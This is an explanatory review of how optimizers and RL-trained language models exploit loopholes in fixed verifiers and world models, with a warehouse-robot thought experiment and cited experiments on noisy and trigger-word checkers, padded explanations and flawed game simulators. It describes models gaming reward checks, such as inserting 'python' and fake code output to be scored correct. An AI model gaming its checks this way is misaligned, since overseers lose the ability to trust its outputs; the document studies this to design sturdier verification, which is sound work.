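# How optimizers exploit loopholes in a fixed verifier or world model, compared with varied human raters

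## Fixed checkers and the planners that search against them

Developers of AI systems often let a program decide whether an output is good enough. The program may compare a model's maths answer with an answer key, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Some safety researchers want to go much further and let an AI system act in the world only after an automatic test has passed its plan. Any such test can be wrong. If it wrongly passes some kind of output, a process that searches for passing outputs may find that kind, and it will keep passing because the test stays the same. When this happens in training, machine-learning researchers call it reward hacking. People who judge outputs also make mistakes, perhaps more of them, but different people tend to make different ones. How much this variety protects against a strong search is disputed.

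### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. The specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The world model predicts an output's effects. The verifier uses both to assess the AI system, or a plan it has proposed, and tries to guarantee that the specification will be met, ideally with a formal proof and otherwise with a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. No output takes effect unless the verifier approves it. The three parts together make up the checker, and a planner is any process that searches for outputs the checker accepts.

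For example, in an imaginary warehouse, robots carry crates from the shelves to a loading dock while people work on the same floor. The specification forbids a robot to come within two metres of a person. The world model contains a floor map, the robots' speeds and the predicted positions of the people detected by ceiling cameras. The verifier steps through a proposed route and accepts it if the model predicts that no person will be within two metres of the robot at any moment. The model's one defect is that it can represent people standing or walking but not crouching. When a worker squats to fill a bottom shelf, the worker disappears from the model, which marks that part of the floor as empty.

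A verifier needs a world model because without one it can check only how outputs relate to inputs, and people care about what the outputs cause. Formally, a world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair (π, *m*), where π is a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The real warehouse enters this calculation only through *m*, so a proof that a route is safe shows only that it is safe in *m*, and the robot could still drive into someone even if the proof has no errors. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a roughly similar real case, in which attackers broke into formally verified computer systems by exploiting the physical properties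 of the hardware.

They acknowledge the dependence and propose to quantify it. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps. Then the plan should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, that comes to about 90 per cent. This holds only if ε bounds the error on the steps the plan actually takes. An average over ordinary warehouse traffic is not enough if the search favours situations where the model is wrong.

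Building caution into the model has a similar limit. Because nobody can predict human behaviour precisely, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list a set of actions each person might take, and that the verifier check the plan against all of them. The warehouse model could allow each worker to step in any direction at any time. This would make the plan much safer around standing workers, but it wouldn't protect crouching workers, because the model doesn't count them as people. Critics doubt that anyone can build an adequate model of an open-ended setting. Advocates answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least state theirs explicitly.

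### Where people decide

Human judgement enters this design early. People write or approve the specification, which Dalrymple and colleagues think should encode society's tolerance for risk and ideally come from collective deliberation. People can also audit the world model. The paper ranks world models by how much safety they would provide, and at one of the higher levels, human domain experts review the entire model. Nobody has to understand the formal proof, because a program of a few hundred human-written lines can check it. Regulators and outsiders can inspect and contest the assumptions. After that, the checker applies the same rule to every plan without further human judgement.

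The idea has had official backing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, and ARIA, a British state research funder, built a programme on it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that people and frontier AI systems would build together to keep an autonomous agent within agreed limits. The page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists £59 million in funding. By May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, had scaled the plan back. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged early international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely and turned to tools for verifying software and infrastructure, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to understand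 and audit with care.

In the warehouse, a safety officer and an engineer review the two-metre rule and the model. The rule is what they wanted, and they approve both without thinking to ask about posture.

### The accepted set and the correct set

The accepted set, A, contains all the outputs the checker passes, and the correct set, C, contains all the outputs that are acceptable. In the warehouse example, A contains the routes on which the model predicts no person within two metres, and C contains the routes on which no person is within two metres. If A and C were identical, a planner would do no harm that the specification forbids, however hard it searched.

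A and C can differ in either direction. An output in C but outside A is a false negative. For example, the model mistakes a coat stand for a person, so the verifier rejects a harmless route and a crate arrives late. An output in A but outside C is a false positive, a wrong output that the checker accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, defines both rates as conditional probabilities. The false-positive rate is the chance that the checker rewards an output, given that it is incorrect.

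A single false positive may be a fluke, but a loophole, or gap, is a kind of output on which the checker repeatedly gives false positives, as it does on every route past a crouching worker. The survey gives real examples. An audit of maths-checking software found a configuration that accepts answers off by one whenever the right answer is 10,000 or larger. In Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, the kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement encodes the intended problem, so a sound proof of a badly written statement passes.

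A false-positive rate also depends on where the incorrect outputs come from. Routes that pass a crouching worker might be a tiny share of the bad routes that random traffic generates, but nearly all of the bad routes that a planner proposes.

### What a search does with the gap

The simplest planner proposes an output, runs the checker and tries again until something passes. Suppose each attempt has probability *p* of being correct and probability *q* of being wrong but accepted, and the checker passes every correct output. Then the share of wrong outputs among those that pass is *q*/(*p* + *q*), however long the search runs. With *p* at 5 per cent and *q* at 1 per cent, one passing output in six is wrong. On a harder task, where *p* falls to 0.1 per cent and *q* stays the same, ten in eleven are wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis of this limit for programs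 and their unit tests, which found that false positives limit what resampling can achieve, no matter how much computing power is used.

The warehouse planner also ranks the accepted routes and takes the fastest. Suppose the direct route to the dock runs down the restocking aisle and takes 60 seconds, while the detour takes 90. When people stand in the aisle, the model detects them and the verifier rejects the direct route. When they crouch to fill the bottom shelves, the model predicts an empty aisle, so the verifier accepts the direct route and the planner picks it. Restocking happens every shift, so the planner sends robots down the aisle every shift while workers are crouching there.

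A preference for speed is enough to make the planner favor the aisle if a model error makes that dangerous route look both fast and clear. The planner doesn't need a goal of hurting anyone or any information about the defect. It uses the same model as the verifier, so its predictions also leave out crouching workers. Without the preference for speed, the robots would still take the aisle occasionally, by chance.

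Dalrymple and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They infer that a specification may need to be highly accurate when a system with strong planning abilities optimizes against it. The warehouse example suggests that world models may need the same accuracy, since its specification was already accurate.

### Training against a checker, and training on ratings

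A route planner can start afresh with each crate, but training is a search that leaves its results in the model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model, the policy, receives a prompt and writes an answer. A verification function returns a fixed reward if the answer passes its check and zero if it fails, and an update then makes rewarded answers more probable. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models on about 30,000 such prompts in mathematics and instruction-following. On school maths problems, its function compares the last number the model wrote with the answer key. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model limits how strongly training can optimize the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used rule-based rewards for its reasoning training and left out learned reward models because its developers had seen reward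 hacking of such models at scale. Fixed rules have gaps too. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the aim is valid reasoning, a right answer reached through flawed steps is already a false positive.

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with a learned reward model as the scorer. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt, 64 in that work. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which sets how strongly the update pushes the policy towards that answer or away from it. In a group of eight with rewards of 0 or 1, the formula in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives an answer that is alone in passing an advantage of about 2.47. If seven pass, each of them gets about 0.35. If all eight get the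 same reward, the policy learns nothing from them. On a prompt too hard for the policy, a wrong answer that slips past the checker may be the only rewarded one in its group, and it then gets seven times the push of a correct answer in a group where seven pass. GRPO has no other way to check whether an answer is correct, so, as Gupta and Joshi put it, it amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

Human ratings usually enter training indirectly. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people would prefer, and the policy trains to score well on that model. RLVR keeps this objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Some systems combine learned and rule-based rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*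 (2024) describes how the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety to the rule-based rewards for reasoning. The ratings can also come from a language model, as in *Tulu 3*, where GPT-4o graded the answers.

Once developers have fitted the reward model, the raters no longer judge the outputs, and the policy searches against a program that imitates the raters. Until someone refits it, that program is as fixed as an answer key. The contrast between fixed checkers and varied human judgement is therefore clear only where several people judge the outputs directly.

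### The argument in four premises

The conclusion in question is that, under strong optimization pressure, a gap in a fixed checker does more damage than a similar rate of mistakes spread across varied human raters. It rests on four premises, and someone could accept any three and reject the other.

1. The checker's error recurs. The warehouse model misses every crouching worker, so every route past one gets the same wrong verdict. If it missed one person in fifty at random, whatever their posture, people would still get hurt, but no aisle would reliably look clearer than it was.

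2. Search reaches the error although testing missed it. The engineers' trial routes went past standing workers, and the planner's routes go wherever the model predicts a fast, empty floor. This premise fails if the gap lies too far from anything the planner would propose, or if the testers search at least as well as the planner does.

3. Success on one task carries over to others. Workers crouch in other aisles, and in every other warehouse that runs the same software. A gap that opened for one crate on one afternoon would be an accident, and a small one.

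4. Varied human raters present no such single target. Three dispatchers who watch the floor will each overlook things, but if two of them must approve a route, a bad one gets through only when two overlook the same thing. How often they do is an empirical matter. Dispatchers who share a camera angle, or who had the same training, could all miss the worker behind the bottom shelf.

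## Random errors and repeatable errors

The first premise was that a checker repeats its errors, as the warehouse model does with every crouching worker. Testing this requires separating repeatable errors from random ones.

### Two checkers with the same error rate

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish two kinds of verifier error. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct, so all wrong outputs are equally likely to be accepted and all correct ones are equally likely to be rejected. Repeatable errors, which they call systematic, depend on some further property of the task or output, such as a keyword or closeness to the right answer, and recur with that property. The false-positive rate stays constant throughout training under random error, but it can change under repeatable error because the model can learn to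 produce or avoid the property.

An average error rate doesn't distinguish random errors from repeatable ones. Suppose two checkers each accept 2 per cent of the wrong answers that a model gives at the start of training. The first accepts them at random. The second accepts any answer that opens with "Certainly", as 2 per cent of the wrong answers happen to do. An audit of the starting outputs would find the same false-positive rate for both. If the model later opens every answer with "Certainly", the first checker still accepts 2 per cent of the wrong ones, while the second accepts them all. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* points out that false positives in deployed test suites are repeatable, since they belong to particular tasks and persist.

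The arithmetic of reward shows why this matters. Take a checker with random false positives at 20 per cent and random false negatives at 10 per cent. A correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. With a perfect checker the gap between them would be 1, and here it is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the 0.2 that every wrong answer collects drops out and only the gap matters. The training signal is weaker, but it still favours correct answers. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes only the size of the signal.)

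If the same checker also accepts every answer that contains a certain phrase, a wrong answer with the phrase always earns 1, while a correct answer without it earns 0.9 on average. The gap between those two answers is −0.1, so training favours the wrong one. If the phrase is rare at the start, the checker's overall figure will still be close to 0.7.

### How much random noise training tolerates

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this gap into a theory of training. They call it *J*, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Let *p* be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, GRPO changes *p* at the rate

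−η · (*J*/σ) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* settles the direction. When *J* is above zero, wrong answers die out. When it is zero the model drifts, and when it is negative wrong answers take over. Noise that leaves *J* positive slows learning without changing where it ends: at *J* = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. This changes if training includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The process then settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on *J*, and more steps won't remove the remaining errors.

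They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on Python problems and flipping the checker's verdicts at random. The model solved about 12.8 per cent of held-out problems before training and 20.8 per cent after training with unflipped verdicts. With 20 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives, the case worked above, it reached 18.6 per cent. At *J* = 0 it barely improved, and at *J* = −0.1 it fell to 0.16 per cent. The runs lasted 1,410 steps, too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have matched the one with unflipped verdicts.

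Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found even more tolerance of errors in a larger model, Qwen3 8B. They trained it on 374 short programming problems with three unit tests each. Each time a problem came up, they flipped every test result for all sixteen of the model's answers with some probability. The table gives the average share of tests passed late in training, measured with the correct results. That share was 0.487 before training.

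| Chance of a flip | Reward on correct tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 |
| 5% | 0.882 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 15% | 0.885 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 25% | 0.876 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If each group is flipped with probability *f*, the expected advantage is 1 − 2*f* times the clean one, a factor of 0.6 at 20 per cent and zero at 50 per cent. The small losses are somewhat uncertain, since there were only 90 validation problems and the 95 per cent interval at 20 per cent noise includes a loss of 2.9 points. Flipping answers one at a time seems to do more harm, because it scrambles the ranking inside a group. With 10 per cent of answers flipped this way, Qwen3 8B scored 0.863 at the last common checkpoint, against 0.884 without noise, though the noisy figure comes from only two runs.

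Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72 per cent on a maths benchmark with the rewards for 40 per cent of questions flipped, against 76 per cent without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent flipped, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Random noise therefore often does little harm, but no known threshold is safe for every model.

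All of these experiments draw new random errors each time. Plesner and colleagues state that theirs "do not model persistent verifier blind spots", the subject of the first premise. They also tried language models as judges, whose mistakes were not randomized. With a small judge, Qwen3 4B, the judge's scores rose during training while performance on the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then declined. The peak was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 when the real tests were used for training. The model seems to have exploited the weaker judge, but the evidence is only suggestive because there was one run per judge and no analysis of what the model learned to do.

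### Errors that arrive together

GRPO's comparison within a group averages out occasional wrong verdicts only if the verifier's errors are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, checked 24,998 groups of eight answers that Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to maths problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers with that correlation carry as much information about the verifier's errors as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53), or about 1.7, independent ones.

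The clustering depended on the form of the answer. It was near zero for answers with units or percentage signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This would make sense if checkers fail on particular notations, since eight answers to the same problem tend to share a notation.

Xin gives another possible explanation. If errors are common on hard problems and rare on easy ones, pooling the two produces a correlation even when the errors on any single problem are independent. The study doesn't separate the two causes or train a model to test the clustering's effects. It measures one checker's errors across many answers, not whether several judges make the same mistake on one answer. The finding is a reason to doubt that errors are independent in real training, but it doesn't show that a model could exploit them.

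### Injecting errors on purpose

Egashira and colleagues tested the effects of repeatable errors using sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could always tell whether an answer was correct. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and added one defect at a time to an otherwise perfect checker. They tracked both the reward each model received and the reward a perfect checker would have given.

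Some defects were random, affecting 20 or 50 per cent of either the wrong answers or the correct ones. Others were repeatable. One version of the checker rejected correct answers that used a common mark for displayed formulas, and another rejected correct answers that lacked it. Two versions accepted numbers within 10 or 100 per cent of the right one. Two more accepted any answer containing a trigger word, "Certainly" or "python". The table shows the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved on a single try.

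| Checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No defect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without the mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
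| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the learning curves into four outcomes. In the ideal case, the checker makes almost no errors and performance rises normally. In a delay, performance lags behind the ideal curve but ends near it. In a plateau, it improves and then stalls at a lower level, and in a collapse it eventually falls, often to almost nothing. Random errors and repeatable false negatives mostly caused delays, although OLMo lost 13 points when the checker randomly rejected half of the model's correct answers. The repeatable false positives in the table all led to a plateau or a collapse.

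The pattern held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But the experimenters tested only one simple task, with defects they designed, and a real checker may have several defects that interact.

### Why one word stalled training and another ruined it

At the start, roughly one answer in five is correct, so an answer without the trigger word earns about 0.2 on average, while an answer with it earns 1. That difference alone makes the trigger more common during training. The later effects of training depend on what else changes when the model uses the word.

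In the "Certainly" case, the model started its answers with that word and then did the sum much as before, usually correctly. Soon nearly every answer passed, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to compare, and the model stopped improving. Near misses stall training in a similar way.

With "python", the model instead wrote a few lines of code and then an "output" for them, although nothing had run the code. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, it gave −33.054. The checker rewarded this as much as real arithmetic, so the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

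Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of all outputs that contain a trigger, computed from the perfect checker's verdicts. A positive value means outputs with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. They then ran OLMo again with about sixty different three-token phrases as triggers, one per run. Among phrases that were common at the start, those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and those with a positive one led to a plateau.

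How often a trigger phrase appeared before training could matter as much as the sign of its conditional advantage. "Reason step by" had a conditional advantage of −0.13 and appeared in 12.8 per cent of outputs before training. When it was the trigger, the model learned to repeat its instructions over and over, and the true reward ended at 0.02. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9 per cent of outputs. With that trigger, the true reward ended at 0.89, close to the result of clean training, and the correct answers didn't use the phrase. Apparently the model learned to do the sums before the rarer phrase could become common.

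### Why a low starting rate gave no protection

As with the warehouse routes, the false-positive rate depends on which wrong outputs the model produces, and these change during training. When the checker accepted near misses, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, because by then most of the model's wrong outputs were near misses.

Egashira and colleagues also cut the near-miss interval in half, keeping only the part above the right answer or only the part below. The new checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and had a lower starting error rate, but training went worse than with the full interval, especially for OLMo, and could collapse. A likely reason is that errors on one side teach the model to overshoot or undershoot consistently, whereas an interval around the right answer still guides the model towards it.

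Making the trigger less reliable helped much more. When "python" led to acceptance only 80 per cent of the time, training was long delayed but did not fully collapse. Qwen's performance fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 per cent, neither model exploited the word and both learned almost normally. A correct answer still earned full reward every time, so the trigger was no longer the best way to earn reward. An error can therefore be tied to a property and still be too unreliable to learn. A group of raters would produce this sort of error if only some of them fell for a given trick.

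### Why false positives do more harm

A false negative denies reward to good work, but the model can often earn it by doing the same work differently. In the most extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every correct answer written in English, so almost no correct answers earned reward at first. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating certain English words. After a delay, both models then learned to solve the problems. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject area, however, the model can't get around it this way and gets no useful signal there.

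*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a false positive rewards bad work, and that a model can find one through repeated scoring, without access to the checker's code.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared the two directions on a task where they could calculate the true reward exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action by citing the relevant features, such as the user's role. There were ten features and 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out which features determined each decision. A good explanation cites those features and no others. The researchers built seven kinds of degraded verifier and trained a model against each.

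One verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. It did not penalize extra features, so the model began to pad, citing eight where three would do. By the end, this verifier's average score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward had raised the true score to about 0.87. A second verifier, which checked for missing features but ignored superfluous ones, also rewarded padding. Its final score was 0.974, while the true score was 0.692.

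Random noise also did damage. When the verifier misread each feature's status 15 per cent of the time, the true score ended at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs. But with ten features, that rate produces at least one error in about 80 per cent of explanations. For a fairer comparison, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. Per unit of this misranking that reached the model, verifiers that on average overrated explanations did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. Overrating reinforced a bad habit that the model could learn, while underrating mostly wasted good examples. The ratio was 3.2 in a second implementation, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the difference is better established than its size. The damage from the sufficiency check fell from 0.218 in the original setup to between 0.017 and 0.096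 in ten replications, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The evidence is mixed on whether false positives or false negatives do more harm when errors are purely random. Rad and colleagues found false positives slightly worse when *J* was 0.3 in both cases (14.6 per cent solved, against 16.0 with false negatives), but Arunkumar and colleagues cite a study of school maths problems that found false negatives more harmful. The asymmetry is clear when the errors are repeatable and the model can learn to cause them.

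### Repeatable errors that did little harm

An error isn't dangerous just because it recurs. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model against a verifier that was missing one of the access rules, so it was wrong about the same situations every time. The model did as well as one trained with the exact reward, because the verifier still ranked explanations in nearly the right order. When Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers of a certain length, most runs were only delayed, because hitting a target length is hard to learn.

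Wrong answer keys fall in between, because they are repeatable but a model can't make a key wrong by changing its answer. Gupta and Joshi report a study that used the model's own mistakes as the wrong keys. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with a tenth of the keys wrong and by 9.8 points with all of them wrong. They use this to reconcile the claim that imperfect verifiers are good enough, which rests on random flips, with the claim that noisy data is destructive, which rests on wrong keys of this kind. They also note that Rad and colleagues' theory still has no counterpart for errors that a model can learn to trigger.

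Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which developers had already trained to follow instructions. The checker would have accepted any answer containing the word "python", but the model never wrote it during training. The measured false-positive rate therefore stayed at zero, and the model learned as if the checker had no defect.

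## Why a planner reaches errors that testing missed

The "python" gap did no harm in the model that never wrote the word, because a repeatable error matters only if something reaches it. Developers have the first chance to reach such errors when they test the checker before relying on it. The second premise was that a planner reaches errors this testing missed, which it could do by trying more candidates than the testers did or by trying different ones.

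### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a tester runs the checker on randomly drawn cases, and each case has probability *r* of exposing a particular error. One case misses the error with probability 1 − *r*. If the draws are independent, these probabilities multiply, so *N* cases all miss it with probability

(1 − *r*)ᴺ

With *r* = 0.001 and *N* = 1,000, the chance that testing misses the error is about 37 per cent, even though a thousand tests hit it once on average. Reducing that chance below 5 per cent takes about 3,000 tests.

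The same formula limits what a tester can conclude from finding no errors. If *N* independent tests find none, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that errors occur in at most about 3/*N* of cases, or 0.3 per cent after 1,000 tests. This holds only if the tester draws the cases after the checker is finished. Passing a set of cases is much weaker evidence if developers adjusted the checker until it passed them.

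### The same odds under search

A planner also draws candidates, and it can draw a great many. Let *p* now stand for the probability that one candidate falls into a gap, and *q* for the probability that it is a correct solution. A search over *k* independent candidates hits the gap at least once with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* = 0.0001, a tester who draws 1,000 cases from the same source as the planner will miss the gap about 90 per cent of the time. A search over 10,000 candidates will find it 63 per cent of the time, and a search over 100,000 will almost always find it.

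As with resampling, if the checker accepts every correct solution, the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is *p*/(*p* + *q*). That share is about 9 per cent when *q* = 0.001, and 99 per cent on a harder task where *q* = 0.000001. A checker that looks dependable on easy tasks can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, where people most want a strong planner.

The 9 per cent applies to a planner that takes the first candidate to pass. A planner that keeps the best-looking of all the accepted candidates can be wrong far more often. Among 100,000 candidates on the easier task, about 100 of those accepted are correct and 10 are wrong. If the wrong ones look faster or cheaper than any correct one, as the route past the crouching workers did, the planner picks a wrong one almost every time.

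So far we have assumed that the tester and the planner draw from the same source. But a real planner, unlike random tests, steers towards whatever its model predicts will bring high reward. Two studies of world models written as code measured the effect of this difference.

### A rule that random games seldom reach

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026), a language model reads a game's rules and some sample play, then writes a program that simulates the game. The program must correctly reproduce every move in a set of randomly played games, usually 40, before it is used. A search algorithm then plans moves by trying them out in the program.

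The main test used a chess-like game on a five-by-five board, in which a player wins by capturing the opposing general. Aguilar Martín added a rule that if both generals are still alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins, whereas the original game would be a draw. This rule decided 2.5 per cent of 3,000 random games and about half of the games between competent planners. However, in a separate, smaller measurement, only 27.5 per cent of the planner's games reached the move limit.

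There is about a 36 per cent chance that the rule decides none of the 40 test games, in which case a program without it gets a perfect score. Such a program also agrees with the true game on at least 98 per cent of the positions the planner visits, because few of them are at the move limit with unequal pieces. To measure the effect of this omission alone, Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand that lacked only this rule, and matched a planner using it against a planner using the true rules. With draws counted as half a win, the planner without the rule had a win rate of 0.404 over 2,400 games. When both planners used the true rules, the rate was 0.495.

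The language model GPT-5.4-mini then wrote 20 programs from a rulebook that left the rule out. Nine passed the test, and planners using them had a win rate of 0.345, compared with 0.499 for planners using the true rules in the matching games. The drop was larger than with the handwritten program, probably because these programs had other small flaws. Ten of the other samples happened to contain a game that the rule decided, and the test rejected every program written from them.

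Aguilar Martín combines the two factors in a formula:

danger = play cost × (1 − *r*)ᴺ

The play cost is the drop in win rate when a planner relies on the incomplete program, *r* is the share of random games that reveal the rule, and *N* is the number of games in the test. Changing the move limit changes how often the rule comes up in random play. The table uses 40 test games and a play cost rounded to 0.12.

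| Move limit | Random games the rule decides | Chance that 40 games miss it | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.8% | 0.01% | 0.000 |
| 60 | 10.7% | 1.1% | 0.001 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10.0% | 0.012 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 35.8% | 0.043 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63.4% | 0.076 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 76.5% | 0.092 |

If the games are independent, the chance of a miss can be calculated exactly. The play cost is measured, and the table assumes that it stays the same as the rule gets rarer. Some evidence supports this assumption. When Aguilar Martín raised the limit from 30 moves to 100, the error became harder for the test to find but not clearly harder for the planner to reach. The share of random games that reached the limit fell from 44 to 7 per cent, while the planner's share stayed between 18 and 28 per cent.

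There is also a limit to how much a flawed program can hurt the planner's play. If the same planner plays twice with the same random numbers, once with the true rules and once with the flawed program, the two games are identical until the search first queries a position where the program differs from the rules. On a scale where a win counts as 1, the flawed program therefore can't lower the planner's average score by more than the probability that the search ever queries such a position.

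Forty games is a very small test, and 200 games would have cut the chance of a miss to 0.6 per cent. The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often serious testing would fail. The missing rule also differs from the warehouse defect because it doesn't clearly steer the planner towards the error. A planner without the rule treats reaching the move limit as a draw, so it overrates that outcome when it is behind on pieces and underrates it when it is ahead. It seems to reach the limit mostly because competent players keep their generals alive.

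### Games where random testing was enough

Aguilar Martín had first looked for this problem in small games with complete rulebooks and didn't find it. Two language models each made five attempts at programming three games: a larger version of tic-tac-toe, the chess-like game without the extra rule, and an abstract board game called Trike. Every program either failed the test or agreed with the true game in almost all the positions the planner reached. Average agreement fell by at most 0.2 percentage points between test positions and planner positions. For ordinary tic-tac-toe, a check of all 5,478 reachable positions found no error that could affect a planner. For games like these, there seems to be no short but wrong program that fits 40 random games.

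Adding odd rules to Connect Four didn't produce errors that a planner reached but testing missed, either. Every added rule that strongly affected a planner's results also decided at least 12 per cent of random games. At that rate, a test of 40 random games would miss the rule less than 1 per cent of the time.

Poker was safe for a different reason. Competent players also avoid the long sequences of raises that are rare in random play. Even when Aguilar Martín allowed six raises per round in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, random play had missed only 5 of the 396 relevant situations that competent players met. A region that is rare in testing can still be harmless if the planner gains nothing by going there.

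### Beacon

Aguilar Martín then built a game, Beacon, in which competent players always reach positions that random players almost never reach. Each of two players has a hidden type, 0 or 1. For eight rounds they take turns choosing between two actions, one safe and one that loses immediately. Which action is safe depends on the player's own type and on how many steps the player has taken. Each player then guesses the opponent's type, which they can work out from the opponent's moves.

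Players who know their own type always survive to the final guess, but two random players get there only once in 65,536 games, because they must choose correctly sixteen times in a row. That is the largest gap possible with two choices at each of sixteen moves. If a random player chooses among *b* actions at each of *d* moves, a planner may reach a position up to *b*ᵈ times as often as random play does. A low error bound from random games can therefore be useless for the planner. In Leduc poker, 8,000 random games without an error put the error rate in random play below 0.04 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but a planner could meet errors up to 6,561 times as often, so its bound exceeds 100 per cent.

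The flawed model in Beacon, also handwritten, infers the opponent's type correctly in every round except the last, where it reverses the answer. A test of 2,000 random games has a 97 per cent chance of never reaching that round, and in the actual test, 8,156 checks found no mismatch. A planner using the flawed model then lost all 1,200 games against one using the correct model. When both sides used the correct model, all 1,200 games were draws.

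Aguilar Martín caught the error by replacing just one of the 2,000 random games with a game that a planner played using the correct model. That game reached the final round and exposed the reversed inference four times, so the test rejected the flawed model. For Leduc poker, if half of the 8,000 test games come from a trusted planner, finding no errors puts the error rate in that planner's own games below 0.08 per cent, with no multiplier.

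The method depends on having a correct model to guide the test. Aguilar Martín deliberately did not use the flawed model to choose the test positions, because it might have avoided the positions where it was wrong. Anyone can run the true rules of a board game, but the only fully correct reference for a warehouse is the warehouse itself, so testers would have to rely on a second imperfect model or watch real plans being carried out. The guarantee also covers only the planner that guided the test, since a different competent planner might reach different states.

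### A cart that keeps driving into a wall

In the board game, the planner reached the error through ordinary good play. In the second study, the error makes a bad plan look good. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, simulated a cart on a straight track. The cart earns a small reward for staying far to the left and a large one for staying far to the right, but a wall blocks the way right and stops the cart dead if it touches it. The flawed world model has the correct equations of motion but no wall.

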